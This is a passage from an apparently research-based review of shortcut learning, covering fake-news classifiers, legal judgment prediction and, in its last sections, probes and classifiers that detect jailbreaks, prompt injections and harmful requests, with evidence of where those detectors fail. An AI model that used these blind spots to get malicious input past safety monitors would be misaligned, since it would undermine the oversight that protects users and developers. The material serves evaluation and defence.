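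Making the weaker feature more blatant, for example by turning every sentence into a dramatic lie, moved the fine-tuned models by 3.7 nats on average and the probes by 0.22. This reversed 58% of the near ties under fine-tuning but only one of the 663 probe contests. With a larger model from the same family, Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning made all the safety-related features stronger. Harmfulness gained the most, and the others mostly stayed weak.

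### What changes the winner

Naming the intended feature in the prompt is the easiest remedy. When the prompt included an instruction to classify passages by, for example, how many specific figures they contained, the fine-tuned model shifted towards that feature in most contests, including most of those the feature had been losing. On the larger model, this worked even when the intended feature was lying. The probes' results barely changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instruction evidently affected the model's answers much more than its representation of the text. This matters for monitoring because developers also use probes to detect malicious prompts, and those probes can fail on unfamiliar datasets.

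In other settings too, naming a feature does not always make a model use it. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 a prompt with 16 labelled examples in which two features matched the label, then tested them on items where the features disagreed. They tried to steer the models towards an alternative feature, such as text length or final punctuation. Without instructions, the version trained to follow instructions used the alternative feature on 30.5% of items, and naming the feature raised this by 24 points. For the version without that training, naming it lowered the figure slightly, from 46.9% to 44.5%. Where the bias was strong, as with sentiment over punctuation, neither instructions nor clearer examples overcame it.

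Reversing the correlation can also change which feature the model learns, which a single strength per feature can't explain. When fine-tuning paired confident with happy and hedged with sad, the model learned mood, but with the opposite pairing it learned confidence. Sycophancy and hedging showed the same kind of reversal. This usually happened when the two features had related activations, but not always, and the study found no rule for it. It rarely happened with probes, as the calculation above would predict, since replacing $\mathbf{b}$ with $-\mathbf{b}$ leaves $\|\mathbf{a}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{b}\|^2$ unchanged.

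When the two cues were close in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which cue the model followed. A forecast for two closely matched cues therefore requires several training runs, and may still be little better than a guess.

### From perfect correlation to a natural corpus

The main contests used data with no conflict items, whereas natural corpora usually have some. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had already studied this case in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They predicted a model's behaviour from how easily it could extract each feature and how many training items were counterexamples, which show the shortcut without the core feature. In a synthetic task where the two features were equally easy to extract, a network stopped making errors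 on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of the training data. When the core feature was much harder to extract, even far larger shares were sometimes not enough. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, where they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels. The share of counterexamples needed ranged from none for the easiest core feature to 50% for the hardest.

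The 2026 study found that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. A related test added one of the two groups in which the features disagree to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature. The model then classified the other such group correctly for 69% of feature pairs, but it consistently failed when the difference in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

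A few exceptions in a natural corpus can stop a model from following a strong cue. Warstadt and colleagues switched most models to the grammatical feature by replacing between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples. The Reuters collection has roughly 180 conflict items for the agency's name, about 0.4% of its articles, which is within that range. But a Reuters article that lacks the name probably still has the rest of the house style, so training on it would teach a model to stop relying on the name without teaching it to judge truth.

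Perfect correlation may also exaggerate the differences between features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), classifiers built on a network's representations were more biased towards the easier feature as both features became more predictive. With weaker correlations, a model may use both. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives an example from real training data, in which the phrase "i hope it is correct" often appeared in answers to two-part maths questions. Changing how many training answers contained the phrase changed how often the model used it, rather than switching the behaviour on or off.

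A natural corpus also contains many cues at once. When the 2026 study extended the design to six features and six classes, probes and fine-tuning no longer fully agreed. Several weak cues can add up, as they do in house style, and a test that compares only two features can't show this. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found a related problem on Waterbirds, where its measure of availability missed a second shortcut because the network learned that shortcut more slowly than the correct label.

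Another limit is that a language model asked to write a "sycophantic" or "emotional" passage may exaggerate the feature or add phrases of its own, which a classifier could learn instead. Using natural text reduces this risk, and Si and colleagues showed that it is feasible by selecting existing reviews and comments in which the features agreed or disagreed. An AI system carried out most of the work in the 2026 study, and its author considers the generated data the biggest concern. The author checked some passages but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, and puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%.

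For the strengths to predict behaviour on a natural shifted corpus, then, several conditions would have to hold:

- The developer measured them on the same pretrained model, with the same training method and a similar prompt.
- The made-up passages express the cue in the form and intensity it has in the source corpus.
- The model can detect the core feature at all, which is doubtful for fake news.
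- The source corpus has too few counterexamples to overturn the ranking, or the prediction takes them into account.
- No untested cue, or combination of cues, is stronger than the ones in the contest.

Even then, the strengths predict only whether the model will follow the cue, not whether following it will cause errors. The 2026 study did not compare its strengths with behaviour on a natural corpus. A fair test would record the predicted ranking of several cues before the new data arrive, then compare it with how often the model follows each cue on its conflict items.

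## A worked case: news classifiers tested on later, differently sourced and independent articles

In September 2026, Verma ran many of these checks on the Reuters news collection, known as the ISOT corpus after the laboratory that compiled it. Researchers still use it, for example in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026). Verma trained ordinary text classifiers on the corpus, then varied the data and the test split to find out what the classifiers' scores measured.

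### Leaks that are easy to remove

Each article has a subject label. The Reuters articles are labelled "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and the fake articles have six other labels. Because no label occurs in both classes, a classifier given only the subject label scored an F1 of 1.000.

The agency's name is a second leak, and duplicates are a third. The collection contains 6,251 duplicate articles, nearly all of them fake. If developers split the data without removing the duplicates, 19% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set, so a classifier can label them correctly by memorizing the training articles.

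To measure the effect of the last two leaks, Verma used logistic regression on the words and two-word phrases in each article. The model scored an F1 of 0.9935 with the leaks and 0.9814 without them, so these two leaks explain very little of the high score.

### A shortcut spread over many words

Verma next deleted the words with the largest weights, along with every phrase that contained them. F1 was still 0.960 without the top 100 words and 0.926 without the top 1,000. Labelling every article fake would score 0.63. F1 was also high with very little data, at 0.933 after training on 543 articles and 0.927 when the classifier was given only the titles.

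Many of the strongest words, such as "said" and "video", are familiar marks of house style. Verma concludes that "the shortcut is not a token; it is a register", meaning a whole style of writing. The deletions are good evidence that no short list of words accounts for the score. They are weaker evidence that style accounts for everything else, because the top 20 words also include "obama", "hillary", "gop" and "minister". The two classes differ in both subject matter and house style, and a random split can't separate the effects of each.

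### Four test sets

Verma compared four linear classifiers and selected the one with the highest validation F1, a passive–aggressive classifier, which adjusts its weights only when it gets a training article wrong or nearly wrong. It was then tested in four ways:

- **Random split:** a fifth of the articles, drawn at random.
- **Later articles:** the most recent fifth by date.
- **New subjects:** Reuters world news and three of the fake subject labels, after training on Reuters political news and the other three.
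- **LIAR:** 1,267 short political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, after training on the whole ISOT corpus.

| Test data | Share fake | F1 | F1 with matched prior | Average precision | ROC-AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 99.1% |
| Later articles | 11.3% | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 | 99.2% |
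| New subjects | 11.9% | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 | 94.8% |
| LIAR | 43.6% | 0.5613 | – | 0.49–0.51 (all models) | 0.5617 | 54.1% |

Verma retrained the classifier for each test, so the rows show results for one training recipe on different data, not for one frozen model. The third test is also limited because more than half of the 3,131 fake articles with the three held-out labels dropped out as duplicates, which suggests that the labels overlap.

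### Why later articles do not expose the shortcut

The publishers' house styles hardly changed over the period, so a classifier would have kept getting the right answer whether it relied on these styles or judged truth. F1 dropped slightly, to 0.9774, but only because fewer of the later articles were fake. When the proportion of fake articles was matched to that in the earlier data, F1 was 0.9914.

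Verma infers that style was stable from the classifiers' success and did not score a style predictor on the later articles.

Better evidence comes from NELA, a collection with many publishers in each class, which labels every article by the reliability of its site. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the language model RoBERTa classified 96.9% of NELA articles correctly on a random split. When no site appeared in both training and test data, its accuracy fell to an average of 80.4%, ranging from below 60% to above 90% depending on which sites the researchers held out. But accuracy showed no clear decline over the twelve months of articles in the following year's edition.

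Zhou and colleagues also assigned the reliability labels to sites at random, so that a model could predict an article's label only by recognising its site. RoBERTa still scored 95.0% on a random split. It can therefore score almost as well as it did with the genuine labels by identifying sites, without learning anything about reliability. With the genuine labels, it may also have used other information.

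### How much of the fall in F1 is real

The selected classifier's F1 fell by 18.4 points, from 0.9905 on the random split to 0.8067 on new subjects. Its error rates, which don't depend on the class prior, changed less. The share of fake articles it caught fell from 98.8% to 95.0%, and the share of real articles it wrongly flagged rose from 0.6% to about 5.5%.

We can use these rates to divide the fall into three steps. The second row of the table is a calculation, and the others are Verma's results.

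| Step | F1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | |
| Fewer fake articles, same error rates | 0.973 | 1.8 points |
| New subjects, with the best possible cut-off | 0.889 | 8.4 points |
| New subjects, with the classifier's own cut-off | 0.807 | 8.2 points |

The first step is the effect of the class prior alone, the second is roughly the real loss in the classifier's ability to tell the classes apart, and the third is the effect of a badly placed cut-off.

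Verma attributes much more of the fall to the prior. Matching the prior on the new subjects raised F1 from 0.8067 to 0.9427, recovering 13.6 of the 18.4 points lost. Both calculations are correct but take the steps in a different order. Most of the fall comes from the higher error rate and the lower prior together.

The later articles are a useful check because almost the same share of them were fake. F1 stayed at 0.977 on these articles, so a low prior does little harm unless the error rates also rise. Average precision depends on the prior too, but it was 0.9964 on the later articles and 0.9475 on the new subjects, so most of its fall on the new subjects reflects worse ranking.

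### A stronger model that loses more

Verma repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model with about 66 million weights, using the same articles and splits.

| | Linear classifier, random split | DistilBERT, random split | Linear classifier, new subjects | DistilBERT, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation F1 | 0.9924 | 0.9992 | 0.9928 | 0.9995 |
| Test F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 | 0.8067 | 0.2592 |
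| Test F1 with matched prior | 0.9905 | 0.9993 | 0.9427 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split but much worse on new subjects. Its validation score did not show this weakness because the validation articles had the same subjects as the training articles. Over five random seeds, its average precision on new subjects had a mean of 0.861, and even the best run (0.923) was below the linear classifier.

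Verma's explanation is that the larger model learned the publishers' style more precisely, and so did worse when the style stopped being predictive. But the real articles in this test still came from Reuters. A model that had learned to recognise Reuters's general house style should have labelled them correctly, yet DistilBERT's scores imply that it classified about 77% of them as fake. It may instead have learned a narrower cue, such as the way Reuters covers American politics, and treated most other articles as fake. Its ROC-AUC stayed high, so it still usually ranked fake articles above real ones, and a cut-off chosen for the new data would have raised its F1 to 0.80.

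The two models also received different text. Verma removed punctuation and digits for the linear classifier but kept them for DistilBERT, and argues that this could only have helped DistilBERT. It probably did help on the random split, but it could have hurt on new subjects, because punctuation and number formats are part of house style and so gave the model more shortcuts to learn. The comparison shows that one pretrained model failed badly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

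An earlier comparison seems to support the same conclusion. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (Iceland, 2023) trained six pretrained language models and six simpler classifiers on headlines or statements from each of five datasets, including ISOT, and tested them on the other datasets. The language models' F1 was mostly close to 0.5 on unfamiliar datasets, while two simpler methods did better overall. One of these, AdaBoost, scored at least 0.748 on the two datasets in which most items are real. However, always answering "real" would have scored about 0.86 and 0.80 on them, so these results are poor evidence that AdaBoost had learned anything that transfers.

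### What the LIAR result can show

On LIAR, ROC-AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the selected classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT, all close to chance. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would be right on 56.4% of the claims. The selected classifier called 70% of the false claims fake, but also 62% of the true ones.

But LIAR is hard for any classifier that sees only the text. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) trained nine kinds of classifier on LIAR's claims and grouped the labels as Verma did. The most accurate got 62.4% right, and an earlier study had reported 62% for RoBERTa. The selected ISOT classifier got 52.0% right, so at most about ten points of its shortfall could come from training on a different corpus.

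The claims are also much shorter than ISOT articles, averaging 18 words compared with 415, and lack most marks of house style. Verma checked that every claim contained at least one term in the linear classifiers' vocabulary, but that term may not reflect house style. The result is good evidence that training on ISOT doesn't teach a classifier to judge short claims, but weak evidence that the classifiers still relied on house style. Verma acknowledges that the test changes the source and length of the text at the same time, and suggests repeating it on full articles from another corpus, such as NELA.

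### The missing agreement figures

Verma does not compare, article by article, the classifier's answers with those of a shortcut predictor. The subject-label model can't serve as that predictor, because it is right on every ISOT article, which leaves no conflict items, and it has no rule for labels absent from its training data.

A better study would build two frozen predictors from the same training articles, one using only style markers, such as weekday names, attribution phrases and image credits, and the other using only words about the subject, such as the names of people, places and institutions. For each predictor and each test set, the researcher would report $q$, kappa on correctness and the two follow rates, with the follow rates given separately for real and fake articles.

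The random split could not show whether the selected classifier relied on style, because the classifier made only 68 errors on the split's 7,766 articles. A style predictor with 95% accuracy would have about 388 conflict items there, so even if all 68 errors fell on those items, the follow rate would be only 18%. A low rate would not show that the classifier ignores style, since it could be using style cues that the predictor doesn't cover.

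The new subjects provide much more data. The selected classifier wrongly flagged about 530 of roughly 9,700 Reuters world news articles. Suppose the style predictor labels 1,000 of these articles fake. If the classifier's errors were unrelated to style, about 55 of the errors would be among those 1,000 articles. If 400 were, the follow rate on these conflict items would be 40%, compared with an error rate of 1.5% on the other articles. That would be strong evidence of a link to style. If the errors followed the subject predictor instead, the classifier would be relying mainly on topic. The same comparison for DistilBERT would test whether it learned house style more precisely.

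The first figure to report for LIAR is the share of claims that contain any of the style markers. If that share is close to zero, agreement on LIAR can't show whether the classifier still relies on style.

Even complete agreement figures would describe only one English-language corpus, mostly from two years of political news.

### Article length as a shortcut

Haroon's July 2026 study tested a simpler cue, article length, by training a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, on one corpus and testing it on another, in both directions. It covered two corpora of Urdu news, two of English news and two of sarcastic or ironic posts. The last column of the table shows how well the same kind of model did when trained and tested on the same corpus.

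| Training corpus | Test corpus | Reported F1 | F1 when trained on the test corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu news, fake articles 3.4 times as long | Urdu news, similar lengths | 0.005 | 0.954 |
| Urdu news, similar lengths | Urdu news, fake articles 3.4 times as long | 0.771 | 0.929 |
| WELFake (English news) | ISOT | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| ISOT | WELFake | 0.251 | 0.986 |
| Tweets | Forum posts | 0.004 | 0.788 |
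| Forum posts | Tweets | 0.642 | 0.688 |

In the first row, the model labeled 99.7% of the articles fake. The paper describes the score of 0.005 as a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, but it matches the F1 for real articles alone. The macro F1 would be about 0.34, because a model that labels nearly everything fake still scores about 0.67 on the fake class.

The difference between the two Urdu directions fits the length explanation. A model trained on articles of similar length could not have learned the length rule, and it kept much of its accuracy on the other corpus. But the corpora differ in topic, with more politics in one and more cricket and entertainment in the other, which could also explain the difference. The experiment that capped articles at 50 words can't separate the two explanations, because real articles in the first corpus averaged only 35 words.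 Many would still have been shorter than the cap, so length remained a usable cue. A more direct test would cut the articles in the second corpus to about 35 words and check whether the model trained on the first now classifies them as real.

The English results are harder to interpret. Haroon attributes them partly to publisher style, since all of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters. But WELFake merges four earlier datasets, one of them called "Reuters", according to *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*. If both corpora contain Reuters articles, a classifier that recognised the agency's style should have transferred fairly well between them. The collapse in both directions therefore needs another explanation, possibly an error in the experiment.

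The sarcasm results add little support. Ironic and non-ironic tweets average almost the same number of words, so length was not a useful cue for a model trained on them. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of that model's test on forum posts, describing it in one place as a repeated collapse and in another as a run that a technical error prevented. A model trained on forum posts and tested on tweets scored only about five points below one trained on tweets.

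### Phrases that reveal a tribunal's decision

A third study, *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), examined a shortcut that directly reveals the answer. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues trained models to predict whether claims before the UK Employment Tribunal would succeed. Such a prediction is useful only before the decision, but the available texts are judgments written afterwards. A phrase like "claimant failed to" may predict the outcome in a judgment but be absent from the documents a lawyer has beforehand.

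The study appeared in July 2026 and covered 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, the models received a short description and a summary of the facts, both of which a language model had extracted from the judgment. The models had to choose between "win", "loss" and "other". Legal experts labelled the 1,128 test claims and marked 289 of them as revealing the outcome. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on these claims than on the rest.

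To test specific phrases, Watson and colleagues used a classifier whose features were the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. The language model DeepSeek picked out 200 of them as revealing the outcome. The researchers then either removed those 200 phrases at different stages or kept only those.

| Condition | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.1 |
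| The 200 phrases removed from the test texts only | 60.9 |
| The 200 phrases removed before training and testing | 61.6 |

The second row shows that the revealing phrases are enough for a fairly good prediction. Two legal experts who saw the same summaries and descriptions scored only about 51. The third row shows how much the full classifier needed these phrases. The loss was just 1.4 points, which could be noise with about 1,100 test claims.

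Watson and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that models can find useful legal information once the shortcuts are gone. Verma found a similarly small loss after deleting the strongest words from news articles, but concluded that the shortcut was spread over the remaining words. We can't tell from the size of the loss which interpretation is right, because a model can compensate for a deleted phrase by using either a legitimate feature or another trace of the same shortcut.

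The list of 200 phrases is also unreliable. Two legal reviewers judged whether each phrase in a sample of 30 revealed the outcome, and they agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with one reviewer on 67% and with the other on 53%. Some revealing phrases therefore probably remained after the removal. Some phrases on the list may also be legitimate, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the name of a common type of claim and would be known before the hearing.

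A more informative test would score the retrained classifier only on the test claims that the experts had marked as free of leaks. The best test would use documents from before the decision, but these are rarely available. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights that used such documents and found lower performance, though they note that the documents may also have lacked legally relevant information.

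## A worked case: detectors of malicious prompts

Companies that build products on language models often use detectors to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Malicious prompts include requests for dangerous information, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules (jailbreaks), and prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in an email, web page or other text the model reads. Many detectors are probes that read a language model's activations as it processes the prompt.

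No single dataset covers all of these prompts, so researchers pool many, and some contain only malicious or only benign prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. After Fomin merged two that shared a format, six datasets were entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed. The benign datasets include a collection of office emails from Enron, and the malicious ones include attempts to make a model reveal a password.

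A probe could therefore identify the dataset and predict its usual label, as the pneumonia network could do with hospitals. Based on Fomin's class counts, a predictor given only each prompt's source dataset would label about 90% of the prompts correctly. Ranking prompts by their dataset's share of malicious items would give an AUC of 0.974.

Pooling datasets also mixes several tasks. A request to email someone's search history to a stranger is an attack if an attacker planted it in a web page, but may be legitimate if the user typed it. A feature that is relevant to the task in one dataset may therefore be irrelevant in another.

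### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin's main probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. Its AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the pooled prompts at random, and 0.997 on the official test splits of six of the datasets. In both cases the test prompts were new but came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so any cue tied to a dataset could still predict the label.

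Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation removes this advantage. The researcher trains a probe on all but one of the datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC for the combined predictions was 0.912. Across four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than in cross-validation.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on new items, dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out | Gap (points) |
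|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, so the gap on Deepset could easily be noise. The larger gaps are too big to be noise. On Enron, for example, the probe wrongly flagged about 17% of ordinary emails when it had not trained on that dataset, compared with 1% when it had.

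Recognising the dataset can't be the whole explanation, because the gap still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. Half of the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, for example, so knowing that a prompt comes from that dataset doesn't help to label it. The probe must have learned a difference between the two classes in Jayavibhav that it could not learn from the other datasets.

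Differences in calibration may also explain part of the fall in the combined AUC. The combined ranking uses scores from separately trained probes, so if one probe gives generally lower scores, its malicious prompts can rank below another probe's benign ones. This probably matters here, because the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Computing AUC within each dataset avoids the problem. On the mixed datasets, the within-dataset AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking itself was poor on at least one of them.

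Fomin also trained two classifiers to name the dataset each prompt came from. The one that used a recoded form of the activations was right 96.6% of the time, and the one that used the raw activations was right 89.1% of the time. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

To test whether the detector depends on the same information, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, then retrained the probe. Its accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to carry information that also helps on new datasets. The effect of removing them ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another.

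### Coefficient retention

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that recodes activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or email formatting. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight, and Fomin measured how well that weight survives when a dataset is left out:

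1. Train the probe on all the datasets and record the weight $w_j$ of each feature $j$.
2. Leave out dataset $i$, retrain, and record the new weight $w_j^{(-i)}$.
3. Divide the new weight by the old one.
4. Repeat for every dataset and keep the smallest ratio:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A negative retention means its weight changes sign in at least one case. Fomin flagged features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts.

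In this invented example with three datasets, positive weights point to "malicious" and negative ones to "benign".

| Feature | All datasets | Without the emails | Without the password attacks | Without the mixed set | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to drop its rules | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| Email header | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Mentions a password | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.25 |

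The first feature passes. The email header is flagged because most of its weight comes from the email collection. The mention of a password is flagged because it points to "malicious" only when the password attacks are in the training data.

Among the 50 features with the largest weights, Fomin flagged 14 (28%) for Llama and 22 (44%) for a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 would flag 14% of the features and one of 0.7 would flag 56%. Six of Llama's 14 flagged features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a simple comparison of these rates would have missed them.

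A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut, because weight can shift between correlated features. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the simplest case, a regression with two identical features. A ridge penalty divides the weight equally between them, while a lasso penalty, which favours zero weights, puts it all on one. Suppose two nearly identical features each have a weight of 1.0, and leaving out a dataset changes the weights to 0.4 and 1.6. The total is still 2.0, so the probe's answers hardly change, but the first feature has a retention of 0.4.

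*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) describes such fluctuations in datasets with strongly correlated features and finds that a ridge penalty, which Fomin also used, suppresses them. Some risk remains because sparse autoencoders often produce overlapping features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that a feature such as "starts with L" can split into several features in a larger autoencoder, and that other features can absorb part of it.

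Taking the minimum makes the measure more sensitive to noise, because one unusual result out of 18 is enough to flag a feature. If the ratios varied independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, about a third of sound features would fall below 0.5 at least once. With a standard deviation of 0.16, close to the average variation Fomin reports, fewer than 2% would. Noise alone therefore probably doesn't explain most of the flags, but it could explain those on the least stable features.

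Retention can also misclassify features. A feature that correctly detects a kind of attack found in only one dataset will lose weight when that dataset is left out, so it will look like a shortcut. A shortcut that works in several datasets will keep its weight and pass as a genuine feature.

Removing all 14 flagged features from the Llama probe lowered its average AUC on the held-out mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features compensate for their removal. Working on other tasks, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that spurious correlations were not the main reason their probes failed, although removing features that looked spurious helped somewhat on shifted data.

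Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes and training the probe so that a second classifier could not identify the dataset. Their average effects on held-out datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7 points, which came from removing the flagged features from the Gemma probe. None came close to closing the gap, though Fomin did not search every setting.

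### A new dataset may bring a new kind of attack

A detector that relies on no shortcut can still fail on a held-out dataset if the dataset contains a kind of attack it has never seen. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) separated the effect of unfamiliar attacks from that of shortcuts better than most studies by building the whole dataset from one set of templates. A fine-tuned language model classified every prompt correctly on a random split, but only 75.5% of prompts when the training data lacked three of the attack types.

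The test prompts in the second case also contained new documents and new attack wording. But the model still caught every attack in two categories from its training data, so unfamiliar wording alone does not explain the drop. When Akhi added 24 examples of two missing types to the training data, accuracy on the relevant test items rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, so most of the original loss came from missing examples.

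Fomin tested the same possibility by holding out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, but accuracy on jailbreaks and on injections in outside text fell by only about one point. Training on another dataset from the same category therefore helped a lot with harmful requests and hardly at all with the other two categories.

The results differed widely even within a category. With each dataset held out in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Fomin attributes such differences to each dataset's formatting, style and structure. The differences could also reflect the content, because the categories are broad and some HarmBench requests include additional context.

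Detection also depends on the form of the input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen published detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates AI agents that use software tools. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts in a third collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu put these texts inside the longer outputs of software tools, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the ones from its training data and 55.8% of the rest, so training on an attack text did not help once the surrounding text had changed. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.01).

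### Shortcuts that survive in held-out data

Testing on a held-out dataset can also miss a shortcut if the training datasets share it. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a clear example in AgentDojo. They built a shortcut predictor that uses none of the text's words, only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the length of the text. When trained on two of the benchmark's four simulated applications and tested on the other two, it had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96.

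The shortcut predictor worked because injections in this benchmark arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer, whichever application the agent is using. To remove these cues, the researchers compared each attack with its "clean twin" (the same moment in the same task without the injection). The predictor's AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

The clean twins are conflict items because their position in the conversation suggests an attack, but they contain none. At the default cut-off, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the twins in familiar applications and 70% in new ones. The probes also flagged almost all of the harmless notices formatted like an injection. Yet the same probes had an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00 in the standard evaluation.

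### Harmless rewrites that keep the original phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in probes that detect harmful requests. They trained each probe on one benign dataset and one malicious dataset, so a probe could get every label right just by telling the datasets apart. Accuracy was above 98% on new items from the same two datasets.

The researchers then trained probes for seven language models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and one of two harmful datasets. On unseen harmful datasets, the probes detected 0% to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They correctly labelled 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, an unseen benign dataset.

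When the harmful training data came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. An overly strict cut-off would explain low detection rates, but not this reversal. One possible reason is that the harmful training items were mostly questions and the benign ones mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would miss harmful instructions. The researchers did not test this explanation, but a shortcut predictor given only the form of the sentence could test it.

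Training on more datasets seems to help. Fomin's probe for the same Llama model caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts when that dataset was held out of training, compared with at most 41.7% here. But the two probes also differed in other ways.

To test whether the probes responded to phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocuous while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A correct probe would classify every rewrite as benign. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, changing their phrasing but keeping their harmless meaning. The table gives results for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign dataset.

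| Language model | Malicious dataset | Accuracy before rewriting | Harmless rewrites called benign | Paraphrased rewrites called benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
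| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes classified about three-quarters of the harmless rewrites as malicious. Across the datasets tested, their accuracy on the rewrites ranged from 8% to 37%. This is strong evidence that a prompt doesn't need a harmful meaning for these probes to flag it.

The result is weaker evidence about how the probes classify prompts they have not seen. The percentages imply that the rewrites covered the training prompts as well as the test prompts. A probe may flag a rewrite that differs by a word or two from a training prompt labelled "malicious" partly because it has memorised the original. Scoring only the rewrites of test prompts would show how much memorisation affects the result.

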